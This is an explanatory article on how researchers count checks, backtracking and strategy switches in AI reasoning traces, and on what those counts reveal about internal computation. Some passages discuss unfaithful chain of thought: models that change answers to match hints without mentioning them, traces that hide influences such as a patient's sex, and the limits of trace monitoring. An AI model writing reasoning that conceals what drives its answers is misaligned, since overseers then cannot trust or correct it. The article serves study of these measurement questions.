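# Counting Checks, Backtracking and Solution Paths in AI Reasoning Text: What the Counts Say About Internal Computation

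## Reasoning text, internal computation and what a count claims

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out working before it gives its final answer. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can run to many pages, and much of it looks like a person's scratch work, with problems broken into parts, methods tried and dropped for others, and earlier lines revisited with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Researchers have been counting these features since early 2025, when the first highly capable model with an openly readable trace appeared. They use the counts to describe how a model reasons and to decide whether training has taught it to correct itself. Both uses assume some link between the text and the computation that produces the answer, and researchers disagree about what that link is.

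### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it runs the question and everything it has written so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states, and passes them to the next layer. The top layer produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The model repeats this for every token it writes, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 forward passes.

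During one pass through a transformer, the design behind most current language models, information moves up through the layers, and a mechanism called attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information can get from the top layers back to the bottom only as a written token, which leaves at the top and re-enters at the bottom as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out in one pass therefore has to pass through the text. For example, if a puzzle shuffles three cups forty times, a model might follow a few swaps within one pass, but for the rest it has to write down where the cups are and read the positions back.

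A model can still do a lot of computation between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform without producing something a person could read. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model they analyzed and 11,662 for the largest. Much of that depth goes into multiplying and summing long lists of numbers, so it does not amount to thousands of steps of reasoning. But a short check, such as noticing that a sum is off, could plausibly happen in the activations without appearing in the text. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) finds that a related measure has grown slowly in open models over recent years. Designs that reason in activations instead of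 text could raise it substantially.

Because the text feeds back into later passes, a sentence in a trace can be a cause of the answer, meaning a different sentence would have led to a different answer. It can also be a report, meaning it correctly describes the computation behind the answer. The written cup positions are probably both. If a model already has the product of 7 and 8 in its activations, it may write out a derivation that matches its internal computation but doesn't change the answer. That derivation is a report but not a cause. The sentence "Let me think about this carefully" may well be neither a report nor a cause.

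*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) contains a clear case of reasoning text affecting a model's decisions. The experimenters replaced the reasoning trace of a model that makes navigation decisions from images, while keeping the images, the instructions and the model the same. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. But text that affects a decision can still omit a great deal of what influenced it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked at hard medical diagnoses that the models almost never reached without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and that influence almost never appeared in the text.

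A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of how the prompt influences the answer. In the faithful case, the prompt influences the trace, which in turn influences the answer. In the unfaithful case, the prompt influences the answer directly, as when a model changes its answer to match a misleading hint but never mentions the hint in the trace. The paper breaks faithfulness into properties that experimenters can test separately. A trace is sufficient if it reduces uncertainty about the answer, complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer beyond what the trace provides, and necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. In these terms, the diagnosis traces were, roughly, necessary and incomplete. Counting how often a model writes "wait" does not measure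 any of these properties.

### The "aha moment"

A passage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, did much to encourage the practice of inferring a model's reasoning from such words. The paper describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, which made attempts at problems more likely if they earned a reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a set format, not on what the trace contained. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer.

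An intermediate version of the model was working on an equation with nested square roots when it broke off and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and began squaring both sides again. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a model learning to rethink. The printed excerpt stops before the solution, so it doesn't show whether the restart helped.

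The revised version of the paper adds counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts. The list includes "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as the more general words "but" and "however". Use of the listed words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages. But part of the spike may be due to longer responses, which leave more room for every word. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length, and response length jumped.

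A text hallmark is a feature of the trace that people take as the sign of a kind of reasoning. The easiest hallmarks to count are reflection markers, words such as "wait" and "hmm" that signal reconsidering. Other studies soon cast doubt on DeepSeek's reading of them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that the base model from which R1-Zero started already produced "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs on other base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. DeepSeek toned down the human-like descriptions after peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but kept the "aha moment".

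### Three claims behind one number

Suppose someone reports that a model "checks its work three times per problem". What has to be true for the report to be right?

The weakest interpretation of a count, the wording claim, is that certain words or passages occurred in the text. Either a keyword list or a second language model acting as a judge can settle this claim if the counting is accurate.

A stronger reading is that the model made checks that could have changed its answer. This checking claim means that if the earlier result had been wrong, the passage would have had a fair chance of correcting it. Reading the trace can make the claim more or less plausible. To establish it, someone has to alter the trace, or plant an error in it, and see what the model does next.

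The strongest reading, the process claim, is that a distinct internal process ran while the model wrote the check, and that this process does not run when the model is only continuing its derivation. Text alone cannot settle this claim because it is about activations.

An invented trace shows how the claims differ. The question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes.

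> Hmm, the train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. Two hours later it is 11:40, and 35 minutes after that it is 11:75. Wait, an hour has 60 minutes, so 11:75 means 12:15. Counting back 2 hours 35 minutes from 12:15 gives 9:40. Let me check that once more: the train arrives at 12:15. The answer is 12:15.

The trace contains three reflection markers, "hmm", "wait" and "let me check", so the wording claim holds with a count of three. The checking claim is less well supported, because only "wait" comes with a correction. "Hmm" comes before there is any result to reconsider, and "let me check" introduces only a restatement, which would not have exposed an error if 12:15 had been wrong. The sentence that counts back to 9:40 is also a check, but a keyword list misses it because it has no marker. The trace arguably contains two checks, and the count includes only one of them.

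Even the correction after "wait" may not have produced the answer, because the model may already have been on course for 12:15 while it was writing 11:75. An experimenter could test this by cutting the trace just before "wait" and making the model answer at once, which is called forced answering. If the model still gives 12:15, the visible correction did not produce the answer. The trace also doesn't settle the process claim, because it is compatible with almost any internal process. The same internal operation might produce all the sentences, or the model might test the arrival time internally while it writes the empty restatement.

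Longer, real traces raise the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes R1's working on a school problem that asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The trace reaches 3 and then reopens the question with "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively". Each time it returns to what "half that much" refers to, and each time it arrives at 3. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues call this behavior rumination, and they do not think it shows the model faithfully monitoring its own progress. The unchanged answer is consistent with real checks that found nothing wrong. It is also consistent with performative reasoning, in which the text reads as deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer internally.

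A stricter definition of a hallmark can require evidence beyond wording. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) counts a change of approach as an "aha moment" only if earlier versions of the model failed the problem and rarely changed approach on it, and if the traces that now change approach succeed more often than traces overall. Such events were extremely rare in more than a million traces. This definition supports a much stronger claim than wording alone would, but it does not measure activations. It also compares groups of traces without altering any of them, so a change of approach could accompany success without causing it.

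### What the text is for

How much one trusts a count depends partly on what one thinks traces do. One view is that they are a working scratchpad. The architecture supports this view, because long serial calculations have to go through the text, so on hard problems some of the text must carry intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that there is reason to expect the scratchpad to be readable, since models first learn to write by imitating human text. They also concede that training on reasoning tasks favors whatever is useful and could make the text less readable if developers scale it up. The argument is a good one for hard tasks taken as a whole, but it does not show which sentences carry the intermediate results, and the one that begins with "wait" may not be among them.

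Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Position*. They grant that writing a trace improves performance, but deny that a reader can take its contents at face value. They argue that a model's "aha", unlike a person's, marks no change of internal state, because the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read.

This seems too quick. The model keeps no separate record beyond the text and what it computes from the text, but something in the activations made "aha" a likely next token, and attention makes those activations available to later tokens. The architecture allows for two explanations: the model could have detected an error, or it could have picked up a habit of phrasing from human writing.

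Their experiments are harder to dismiss. The group trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using as traces the step-by-step records of A*, a standard search algorithm. Some of the models were trained on traces that belonged to different mazes. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and dipped only when the two kinds were mixed. In question answering, models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed models trained on correct traces. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may be a learned addition to the prompt, a string that makes the right answer more likely whether or not it means anything to a person. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and warns against relying on traces for safety monitoring. The maze results show that a trace can help without being meaningful, but this doesn't establish that the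 English traces of a large model are meaningless. The navigation model whose decisions collapsed when its trace changed suggests that some models do depend on what the text contains.

A trace might help because of its content, or only because writing it adds forward passes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares these two explanations and reports evidence in favor of content. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the reasoning happens in the activations, but it also describes what evidence would favor the text. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, the same amount of extra computation without the content should not bring the same gain, and the model should commit to an answer after the text, not before.

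Many researchers take a position in between. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens are an important part of the process leading to the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps toward it, but are not a faithful explanation of the computation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compares the length of traces with the effort people spend on the same problems. Length tracks quite fine details, such as how much more difficulty carrying adds to a sum in one format than in another, and the match with people improves in larger models. This would be odd if the traces were only for show. Even so, length can track difficulty when individual sentences misdescribe the computation. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that psychologists can validly compare trace features with human response times only if those features capture a meaningful computation,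 and that they may instead be artifacts of style.

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* brought the dispute to a wider public. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that traces improve results but are not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed without harm. Kambhampati called the traces "mumblings", like muttering to oneself to jog the memory. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubted that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful traces.

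Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended the models, saying that some well-known critical results were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He meant Apple's results, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on certain puzzles. This part of his reply concerns what the models can solve, and a model could solve all of those puzzles while its trace misdescribed how it did so. He also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and he pointed to the chain of thought the company had released for its solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine notes that this document was a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and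 Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy, so outside researchers do most of their counting on open models. Everyone Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings from those models may not carry over to the newest systems.

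## How checks, backtracking and solution paths are counted

Researchers must decide what a check is before they can count checks, whereas counting the word "wait" takes only a text search. Some use a fixed list of words and phrases. Others give a second language model, called the LLM judge, written definitions of the behaviors to label or count. Still others have the judge split the trace into steps and label them one at a time. These methods, and even two versions of the same method, can produce quite different counts for the same trace.

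### Keyword lists

To use a keyword list, researchers choose the terms, search each trace for them with software, and apply a rule that turns the matches into a number. In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a list of 17 terms to test whether their training method, which shortens a model's responses to easy problems, also suppressed reflection on hard ones. Nine of the terms are variants of "recheck", "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "rethink". Six are words or phrases for checking or retrying, such as "verify", "try again" and "double-check", and the last two are "wait" and "yet". They classified a response as "reflective" if it contained at least one of these terms.

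On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, 94.6% of responses were reflective after ordinary reinforcement learning and 93.8% after training with CODA. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method leaves reflection on hard problems intact. That may be true, but the responses averaged between 7,000 and just over 8,000 tokens, and a text that long could easily include "yet" for some other reason. Two rival methods that penalize length more heavily scored 89.8% and 86.9%. The four methods rank in the same order by average response length on these problems as by reflection ratio, so the ratio could be measuring length as much as reflection.

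In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a much larger change on a similar measure. They looked for words such as "wait", "rethink" and "verify" in 500 responses to physics problems and found them in 309. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on structured example traces that describe the physical system before calculating anything. Afterwards, 5 of 500 responses contained such a word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model now sets up the problem correctly at the start and has less to correct. But the count would also fall if the model had merely picked up the style of the new traces.

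The most carefully specified list comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict the products of reactions, using reasoning traces written by a larger "teacher" model. Their list groups phrases that mark reversal ("wait", "hmm", "scratch that", "I made a mistake"), revision ("instead", "rather than", "let me reconsider") and branching ("alternatively", "another possibility", "could also be"). It also includes a few formatting tags with names such as "revision". The software ignores capitalization, matches whole words only, and searches only the reasoning trace. The team froze the list before running its experiments on the models' reasoning, so it could not adjust the terms to suit the results.

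Freezing a list prevents that kind of tuning but doesn't make its terms accurate. Unlike "scratch that", which nearly always signals a change of mind, "rather than" often appears without one. A chemist may write that a reagent attacks the nitrogen rather than the oxygen without having believed anything else. One word can also dominate a long list. "Wait" made up 87% of the matches in the reversal group, and leaving it out cut the rate from 11.9 to 6.2 matches per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B, the open model that the team started from. Aneesh and colleagues call their count a surface measure, say they have not yet checked it against human labels, and use it only to compare conditions.

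### Judges with written definitions

A judge works from descriptions of behaviors, so it can recognize a check that uses none of the expected words. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, introduced a set of four behaviors that later studies have borrowed. They picked verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining because these depart from straight-line derivation and are easy to identify in text. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, a report on a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote stricter definitions that also say what to exclude:

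| Behavior | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Testing a result the model already has against a known condition | Producing a new result |
| Backtracking | Acknowledging that a step was wrong or an approach failed, then changing direction | Going on to the next computation |
| Subgoal setting | Announcing an intermediate target before working on it | Computing an intermediate value without announcing it |
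| Backward chaining | Starting from the desired outcome and asking what must be true for it to hold | Rewriting an expression on the way forward |

Suppose someone is planning to catch a 6 p.m. flight. "I have to be at the airport by 4, so I must leave home by 3" is backward chaining. "First I'll find out how long the drive takes" sets a subgoal. "Leaving at 3 gets me there at 4:10, which is too late" is verification. "So the car won't work, and I'll look at trains" is backtracking.

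Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. They asked it about each behavior separately, gave it examples, and had it count the distinct occurrences. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. One example of verification in the prompt was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22", which contains no keyword from either list above.

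The judge can still label only what the model writes. Early in training, one of Gandhi and colleagues' models wrote out comparisons such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it mostly stopped and tried one combination after another until it found the right one, which they describe as implicit checking. A judge that counts stated comparisons would record a drop in verification at that point, although the model may have been testing its combinations just as before.

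Other judges record whether a behavior appears in a trace, but not how often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark nine behaviors as present or absent in each of 15,282 traces. The behaviors include self-correction, defined as revising or correcting a previous step or claim, and hypothesis testing, which covers considering alternatives, cases or interpretations.

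### Labeling a trace step by step

Pardinas and colleagues wanted to account for all the text in a trace, including the parts that show none of the four behaviors. They had GPT-5.4 cut each trace into consecutive pieces that reproduce the original exactly when joined. They then used a second prompt to assign each piece exactly one of eight labels. Four are the behaviors in the table. The others are problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer, and "other", which covers repetition and filler and which they call non-productive.

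This method measures the percentage of steps that receive each label. On problems from the 2025 AIME, verification rose from 5.3% of steps before reinforcement learning to 8.1% after it, and backtracking rose from 5.6% to 6.4%. Backward chaining rose from almost zero to 1.0%, which Pardinas and colleagues consider too rare to support a conclusion. Non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%.

Two features of the procedure affect these figures. First, the segmenter determines where each step ends. If it puts a failed check and the change of direction that follows into one step, that step gets a single label and one of the two behaviors is not counted. Second, the classifier must relabel a step as "other" if its conclusion already appears earlier in the trace, even when the step looks like verification. This rule removes empty restatements, as intended, but it could also remove real checks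 that succeed. For example, someone who adds a column of figures from the top down, then checks the total by adding from the bottom up, ends with a number that is already on the page. A check that finds an error ends with something new and keeps its label, so the procedure may well undercount successful checks.

### Solution paths and changes of approach

A solution path is a stretch of the trace that pursues one approach or one candidate answer, and a strategy switch is the point where the model leaves one path for another. A model can switch without adding a new approach, because it can return to an earlier one. If it tries factoring, turns to substitution and then goes back to factoring, it has switched twice. Someone who counts distinct approaches would report two paths, while someone who counts every stretch separately would report three.

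Counting branching phrases, as in the chemistry study, gives a rough count of solution paths, since "alternatively" usually introduces one. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, instead used an LLM judge on tasks where a model must find the best explanation for some observations. Their "branchiness" score reflects how far a trace explores distinct candidate explanations of the same observation. A separate backtracking score covers cases where the model explicitly identifies a flaw and changes direction, and a third covers cases where it actively refutes rival explanations.

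Their results show why it helps to count backtracking and branchiness separately. When they trained a model only on whether its answers were correct, backtracking rose from 0.69 to 0.93 while branchiness fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. The traces changed direction more often but explored, if anything, fewer explanations. A single "exploration" score might have shown no change. The reward in their main training method had three parts. An automatic check scored correctness and an LLM judge scored the other two, which Salimi and colleagues warn makes the evaluation potentially circular. They recommend adding human evaluation.

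### One trace under three instruments

The following trace is invented. The question is how many crossings a ferry needs to carry 43 cars if it holds 8.

> 43 cars wait at the dock, and the ferry holds 8. First I need the number of full crossings. 43 divided by 8 is 5.375, so 5 crossings. 5 crossings carry only 40 cars, which leaves 3 behind. Rounding down fails here, so I should round up instead, which gives 6. Let me double-check: the ferry needs 6 crossings.

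The table compares CODA's 17-term list, the chemistry study's phrase list, and the labels a judge would probably assign under the rules of Pardinas and colleagues.

| Passage | 17-term list | Chemistry list | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 cars wait at the dock | match ("wait") | match ("wait") | problem setup |
| First I need the number of full crossings | none | none | subgoal setting |
| 43 divided by 8 is 5.375, so 5 crossings | none | none | forward reasoning |
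| 5 crossings carry only 40 cars | none | none | verification |
| I should round up instead | none | match ("instead") | backtracking |
| Let me double-check: 6 crossings | match ("double-check") | none | other |

Each keyword list finds two matches. The only match they share is a false positive, because it refers to cars waiting rather than the model reconsidering. Both lists miss the sentence that exposes the error because it contains no marker. The judge finds one verification and one backtrack. A judge without the rule about repeated results might count the last sentence as a second verification.

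Either list would be easy to fix for this trace, by dropping "wait" or adding "leaves 3 behind", but the next trace would need different fixes. Some of the errors might cancel out over thousands of traces, but they won't if the models being compared write differently, for instance if only one restates the question at length.

### Choices that change the result

One of the easy training problems in CODA is about a man who "decides to wait for the new model to come out", and a response that repeats this sentence counts as reflective because it contains the keyword "wait". Counting "wait" only at the start of a sentence would remove this error and the one about the ferry, but it would also miss real reconsiderations in mid-sentence, such as "so that gives 40, no wait, 48".

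Normalization, the choice of what to divide a count by, can matter more than the choice of words to count. In the chemistry study, every Qwen3-8B trace contained at least one phrase from the list, compared with 10.6% of the teacher's traces, a roughly ninefold difference. Per 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B used 11.9 of these phrases and the teacher used 0.23, a roughly fiftyfold difference. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures how many traces contain any backtracking phrase, while the second measures how densely such phrases occur.

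The share of traces with at least one match also stops being informative near 100%. Qwen3-8B's outputs averaged 3,934 tokens, or roughly 47 matches each. Most of those matches could disappear and nearly every trace would still contain one. A rate per 1,000 tokens has a different weakness, because it changes whenever the rest of the text gets longer or shorter. Aneesh and colleagues search only the trace but, for the models they sampled, divide by the length of the whole output. A longer final answer would therefore lower the rate even if the reasoning stayed the same.

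Figures from Pardinas and colleagues show how much a result can depend on whether steps are counted as a share of all steps or per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning left the number of steps per trace about the same but cut the tokens per step by about 35% on correct responses. As a share of steps, verification rose by about half and non-productive steps fell by a third. If the 35% cut held for all responses, verification steps per 1,000 tokens more than doubled and non-productive steps hardly changed. The number of checks per problem, reported with the length of the trace, is probably a better measure of how much checking a problem received.

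Categories can overlap or exclude each other. Gandhi and colleagues ask about each behavior separately, so the judge can count one passage as both verification and backtracking, and adding the four counts could count that passage twice. Under the one-label rule of Pardinas and colleagues, the shares add up to 100%, so when one label's share rises, another's must fall. A fall in the share of verification might mean only that the model wrote more setup.

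The last choice is what the judge is shown. Nyandwi and colleagues give theirs the question, the correct answer and the model's full output. Knowing the answer helps a judge tell a successful correction from a change for the worse, but it can also bias the labels. A judge may read the same hesitant sentence as sensible caution in a trace that ends correctly and as confusion in one that doesn't. Some of the correlation between the label and correctness would then come from the judge. Salimi and colleagues compute their process scores from the reasoning trace, separately from the scoring of the final answer. This reduces the problem, though a capable judge can often work out whether the answer is right.

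### What agreement between judges shows

Researchers usually defend a set of labels by showing that a second judge, or a person, assigns the same ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which the two agree, but this can be high by chance. If backtracking is rare, two judges who say "no" almost every time will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

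Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, at their own rates of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

*AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic measure with an LLM judge on whether the answers of tool-using AI agents rest on the evidence those agents had gathered. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. The automatic measure labelled 20.9% of answers as resting on the evidence, and the judge labelled 6.4% that way. Random labels at those rates would agree on 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or about 75.4%, of the traces, so kappa is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or only about 0.09.

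Kappa can also understate agreement when one label dominates, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), two people agreed on 85% of their judgments about models of recorded computer sessions, but their kappa was 0.48. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.79 for the same judgments. The raw agreement and the frequency of each label are worth reporting along with either statistic.

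Broad labels are easier to reproduce than fine ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) had an LLM judge and two people decide whether a model had mainly tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge's kappa with each person was 0.94. Agreement is lower when judges are asked about many separate behaviors, with an average kappa of around 0.5 in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues. *BiasTrace* (2026) compares a judge's labels with human ones on 100 traces and rightly drops two labels, "missing logic" and "unresolved", because their kappa was below 0.3. It would help if more studies reported agreement for each label, since an average can hide an unreliable one.

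Even a kappa of 1 would show only that different readers find the same thing in the same text. Suppose a model is told to copy the ferry trace word for word. The copy contains the same verification and the same backtrack, so every judge will label it as before. But the model did not have to discover that 3 cars were left behind, because the sentence was already in its input. Human labels can't distinguish the copy from the original either, since people read the same words as the judge. Nyandwi and colleagues define their categories by the role a passage plays in the trace, and do not claim that the categories correspond to particular mechanisms inside the model.

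## Whether counts track correctness, difficulty and training

Even when judges agree on a label, it may not predict anything. If checks and changes of approach are signs of good reasoning, traces that contain them should end in correct answers more often, at least on problems of equal difficulty. Researchers have tested this by comparing traces, without altering any text or looking at activations. They have also asked whether harder problems or training make checks and changes of approach more frequent. Hard problems tend to produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers, which weakens most of these comparisons.

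### Behavioral Lift

Nyandwi and colleagues measure the link between a behavior and correct answers with a statistic they call Behavioral Lift. For a behavior b, such as self-correction, it is

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

If 70% of traces with a self-correction end in the right answer and 60% of traces without one do, the lift is +10 percentage points. Nyandwi and colleagues present lift only as a description. A behavior can have high lift because it helps the model reach the right answer, or because it tends to appear when the model is already likely to reach it.

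The 15,282 traces come from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, seven of which read images as well as text. Eight of the 15 are "thinking" models, trained to write a long trace before answering. The others serve for comparison and are mostly "instruct" models, trained to follow instructions without a long trace. The six benchmarks include visual puzzles, logic questions, mathematics and exam questions that require specialist knowledge.

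To test how much the labels depended on GPT-4o, the researchers had three other models label 600 of the mathematics responses. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa, was 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction, 0.71 to 0.79 for expressed uncertainty and 0.51 to 0.59 for hypothesis testing. The researchers also checked 720 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 95.1%.

The table shows how often each behavior appeared on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its lift across all the text-only traces.

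| Behavior | Thinking models | Comparison models | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 |
| Evidence citation | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 |
| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 |
| Self-awareness (noting what the given information cannot settle) | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
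| Confidence calibration (confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning) | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Knowledge alignment (using the right concepts for the subject) | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty are far more common in thinking models, and they have the three lowest lifts. Thinking models write longer traces, but this explains only part of the difference. Among text traces of similar length, the three behaviors were still more common in thinking models in every length group except the shortest.

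The ranking was similar for seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Self-correction had a lift of +14.1, hypothesis testing −2.5 and expressed uncertainty −23.2. The judge labeled only these models' visible responses, so the figures are weak evidence about any hidden traces.

### What the judge knew

GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labeled the traces, and it recorded whether the model's answer was right in the same evaluation. This matters most for confidence calibration, which has one of the highest lifts in the study. Text traces labeled as calibrated reached the right answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for other text traces.

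These figures are suspicious. Under the study's definition, a trace that reasons badly, expresses uncertainty and reaches a wrong answer is well calibrated, but GPT-4o almost never labeled such traces that way. Of roughly 3,150 text traces with wrong answers, about 970 expressed uncertainty, yet only about 20 were labeled calibrated. Some of the uncertain traces may have ended in a confident conclusion, which would be poor calibration, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did. More likely, GPT-4o rated calibration lower because the answer was wrong. Much of the lift would then exist because the calibration label partly measures correctness itself.

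In reply, Nyandwi and colleagues point to lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Only 3.4% of these were labeled calibrated in the text traces, compared with 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning, so the label tracks more than the final answer. But GPT-4o assigned all these labels in one response, and its general impression of each trace could have produced the same pattern. The team also flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and found the ranking largely stable, which rules out careless errors as the explanation but doesn't address errors that depend on whether the answer was right. The obvious remedy is to relabel the traces with a judge that does not see the answer.

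A prompting experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small thinking model, offers some independent support. When the team told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant concepts and notice missing information, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. Telling it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%. The drop was larger on a harder set of mathematics questions, from 58.4% to 46.3%. But each prompt changed several things at once, and the share of calibrated traces on MATH-500 rose only from 58.6% to 62.0% under the first prompt, so better calibration may not be what raised accuracy. On GPQA, the doubt prompt increased the share of calibrated traces from 15.6% to 23.3% while accuracy fell slightly, which is some evidence that the calibration label does not simply reflect whether the answer was correct.

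Self-correction is probably less prone to this bias, though not immune, because a judge can point to the sentence the model revised.

### How difficulty can reverse the result

Even with perfect labels, lift can mislead when traces from easy and hard problems are pooled. Suppose a model produces 200 traces, half on hard problems and half on easy ones, and writes checks mostly on the hard ones.

| Problems | With a written check | Without one | Lift (points) |
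|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 traces, 50% correct | 20 traces, 40% correct | +10 |
| Easy | 20 traces, 95% correct | 80 traces, 90% correct | +5 |
| All | 100 traces, 59% correct | 100 traces, 80% correct | −21 |

Traces with a check are correct more often on hard problems and on easy ones, but less often overall. The 100 traces with a check contain 59 correct answers, 40 to hard problems and 19 to easy ones. The 100 without a check contain 80, 8 to hard problems and 72 to easy ones. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the traces with checks come from problems the model often gets wrong anyway. The same effect can make a behavior that appears mainly on easy problems, such as stating an answer with confidence, look better than it is.

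Real models seem to express uncertainty more often when a task is harder for them, though not consistently. Thinking models that read images expressed uncertainty in 51.6% of traces on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark on which they scored 77.5%. The share rose to 68.9% on a general exam benchmark, where they scored 59.2%, and to 85.1% on visual puzzles, where they scored 36.5%. Text models did not follow this pattern, expressing uncertainty in 25.0% of traces on logic questions, where they scored 54.1%, but in 43.5% on MATH-500, where they scored 81.4%. The kind of task evidently matters as well as its difficulty.

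Nyandwi and colleagues also computed lift among responses of similar complexity. For models that read images, self-correction had a lift of +20.1 points overall, but +21.9, +28.1 and +39.8 points in three successive complexity groups. Pooling all the responses made self-correction look weaker than it did in any of these groups. Complexity is an imperfect measure of difficulty here because GPT-4o assigned the scores and the highest score depended partly on self-correction.

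Differences between models can confound the results, just as differences between problems can. On MathVista, the lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 points for models with 2 billion parameters to +5.9 for models with 32 billion. These figures pool the thinking and instruct versions of each size, and the thinking version wrote most of the self-corrections. It was 18.3 points more accurate than the instruct version at 2 billion parameters, but only 1.7 points more accurate at 32 billion. Much of the fall in lift may therefore reflect this shrinking gap rather than a change in what self-correction does.

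### Several answers to the same question

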